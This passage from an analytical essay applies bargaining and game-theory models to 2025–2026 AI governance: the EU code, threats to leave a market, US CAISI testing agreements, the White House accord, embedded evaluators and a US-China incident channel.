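Companies can still refuse the code's terms after signing it. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and when the code changes, the Commission will invite companies to sign the new version, so having signed the old one would not bind a company to a stricter update. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about four more initial signatories than the Commission's list had a year later. Withdrawals could explain the difference, but so could mergers or an outdated list.

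### Threats to leave a market

A developer that dislikes both the code and the law behind it can threaten to take its products elsewhere. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this bargaining as a game played in steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate.
2. Each company complies or evades the rules.
3. If a company evades them, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates it.
4. A company may leave the market altogether.

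Each side decides by working out what would happen next. Suppose a market is worth 10 to a developer, compliance costs it 4, and the fine for evasion is 12. Evasion would do 3 in harm to the public, and enforcement would cost the government 2, so the government would enforce the rule. The developer expects this and complies, which leaves it with 6. If enforcement cost 5, the government would tolerate evasion and the developer would ignore the rule.

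In this example the developer's threat to leave is a bluff, because leaving is worth 0 to it and complying is worth 6. But the government may not know the developer's costs. If they were 11 instead of 4, the developer would leave. Suppose the public loses 5 if the product is withdrawn and gains 3 if the developer complies. The government should then drop the rule if it thinks the chance of the higher cost is above three eighths. A developer with low costs therefore benefits if the government overestimates that chance.

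Delaying a product is more convincing than threatening to delay it, because the developer gives up revenue. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided releasing their latest AI models in Europe and have blamed legal uncertainty. These decisions are consistent with both high compliance costs and an attempt to get better terms.

Moving a headquarters is a different threat from leaving a market. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the provider has its offices, so a developer can't escape it by moving to Texas. The threat to relocate matters more to a government that wants the jobs and tax revenue. Newsom's 2024 veto message opened with the number of AI companies in California.

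Governments also compete with one another, and Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that this forces a choice between two problems. If countries tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit the laxest ones (regulatory arbitrage). If each country insists on its own rules, companies have to build separate products and lose economies of scale (fragmentation). Groups of countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules to avoid both.

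When Lancieri and colleagues wrote in 2025, the Trump administration had just rescinded several of its predecessor's safety measures, and Congress was considering the moratorium on state laws. They read both as an invitation to companies to move operations to the United States. But the moratorium failed, and by the summer of 2026 the same administration was asking developers to submit their models for review.

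### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government tests advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

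CAISI's security testing agreements are separate deals between the government and each company, and their terms can change without the other companies' consent. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

The National Law Review reported that in early May the administration was also considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some models. This made it riskier to refuse voluntary tests, because a developer that refused might be tested anyway. It is not publicly known whether this persuaded any of the three companies to sign.

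The threat of licensing receded within a month. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to models before release, and it disclaimed any authority to require a licence (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

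A draft in May gave the government up to 90 days of access to a covered model before the developer could share it with its other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), so the limit moved 60 days across the 76-day gap between the draft and the industry proposal. Companies were in a strong position to ask for a shorter period because they could decline to give access.

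On 4 August the White House presented a framework for these reviews to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the contents from sources and other reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it does not clearly define either term. Developers would hand over models nearly ready for launch for up to 30 days, during which their own employees would have limited access to them.

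Coverage, depth and disclosure are all at issue here, and the terms agreed on disclosure make the other two hard to judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it.

Developers are tempted to defect because one that skips the review can release its model up to a month before a rival that accepts it. They may resist if customers come to prefer models that the government has seen, which is what smaller companies worry will happen. Nolan reports that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Some observers think this spares those developers a burden, while others think it will push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. If the second group is right, the companies that took part in the negotiations have gained from a deal that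 harmed those that did not, as the regulator and the developer did in the earlier trade that hurt a third company.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is wider and vaguer. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

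Meta and xAI both signed the accord, though they had refused all or most of the EU code. One likely reason is that the accord has no copyright provisions and no regulator to decide whether a company has complied. The companies also kept control over how demanding the audits will be, because the accord leaves them to meet and develop standards. It does not create a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

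In the terms of the running example, the six companies agreed to have evaluations without agreeing how deep they should be. Such an agreement is easier to get everyone to sign, and signatories have less reason to leave it, because staying in may require very little of them. Barrett described a similar choice between broad but shallow treaties and narrow but deep ones.

The accord may still affect later bargaining. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators who want mandatory audits can now cite six companies that have accepted audits in principle, but the companies can answer that a law is unnecessary because they are already doing the audits.

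### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific commitment two weeks earlier. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged that his company would match this.

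This is matching on one issue, where both companies make the same concession and each gains because its rival bears the same burden. Unlike a trade across issues, it doesn't require the parties to have different priorities.

Suppose each company gains 3 if both host evaluators and nothing if neither does. A company that hosts them alone loses 2, and its rival gains 1 from the greater public trust. Neither would want to start while the other holds back, but once one has committed, the other does better to match it (3) than to hold back (1). If the company that held back gained 4 instead, because it could use the time to get ahead, it would do better to promise evaluators and then delay them.

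A single company can admit evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps, but it can't take the other two alone because they require coordinating an industry. By committing only to the first step, Anthropic avoided making evaluators' access depend on agreements that might never come. It also gave up a chance to offer that access in exchange for agreement on the other two.

### The US-China dialogue

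The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have agreed on much less. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping decided to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents.

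The announcement left most of the terms open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, and that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the US wording.

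In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether officials also held the round of talks due by November.

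China described the September agreement on AI as one part of an eight-point consensus that also included tariff cuts on 30 billion dollars of goods. The consensus is a package in form, but neither government has said that it accepted the AI terms in return for the tariff cuts. The more obvious trade would involve chips, since China wants access to advanced American processors, and the United States wants to know about dangerous incidents and to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals.

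The two governments have mostly kept chip exports separate from their AI talks. In May Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip exports to several countries and on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but China still promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the Shenzhen meeting. If the warning channel had depended on a deal over chips, this dispute could have destroyed it, though an agreement that survives because it requires so little of either side also achieves little.

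The channel has to be self-enforcing, since neither government would accept a court's judgment on whether it had given a warning in time. Suppose each side has one serious incident a year. Reporting it means a loss of 2 in embarrassment and lost secrets, and hearing about the other side's incident is worth 5. The channel is then worth 3 a year to each government, or 30 today if it discounts the future by 10 percent a year. A government that hides an incident avoids the loss of 2 but risks losing the 30, so it should report if the chance of discovery is above about 7 percent.

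Each government must learn of an AI incident before it can tell the other. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that each would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The bargaining between governments therefore depends on domestic disclosure rules that legislators and developers are still arguing about.

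A coalition cycle is impossible with only two governments. One could arise if a third power, such as the European Union, had to choose between an American and a Chinese agreement, and the United States and China tried to outbid each other. A channel for warnings would not force that choice, because a government can warn two others as easily as one. Exclusive access to chips or markets might force it, and the harmonised groups of countries that Lancieri anticipates could offer both. There is no record so far of a government leaving one AI agreement to join a rival one.
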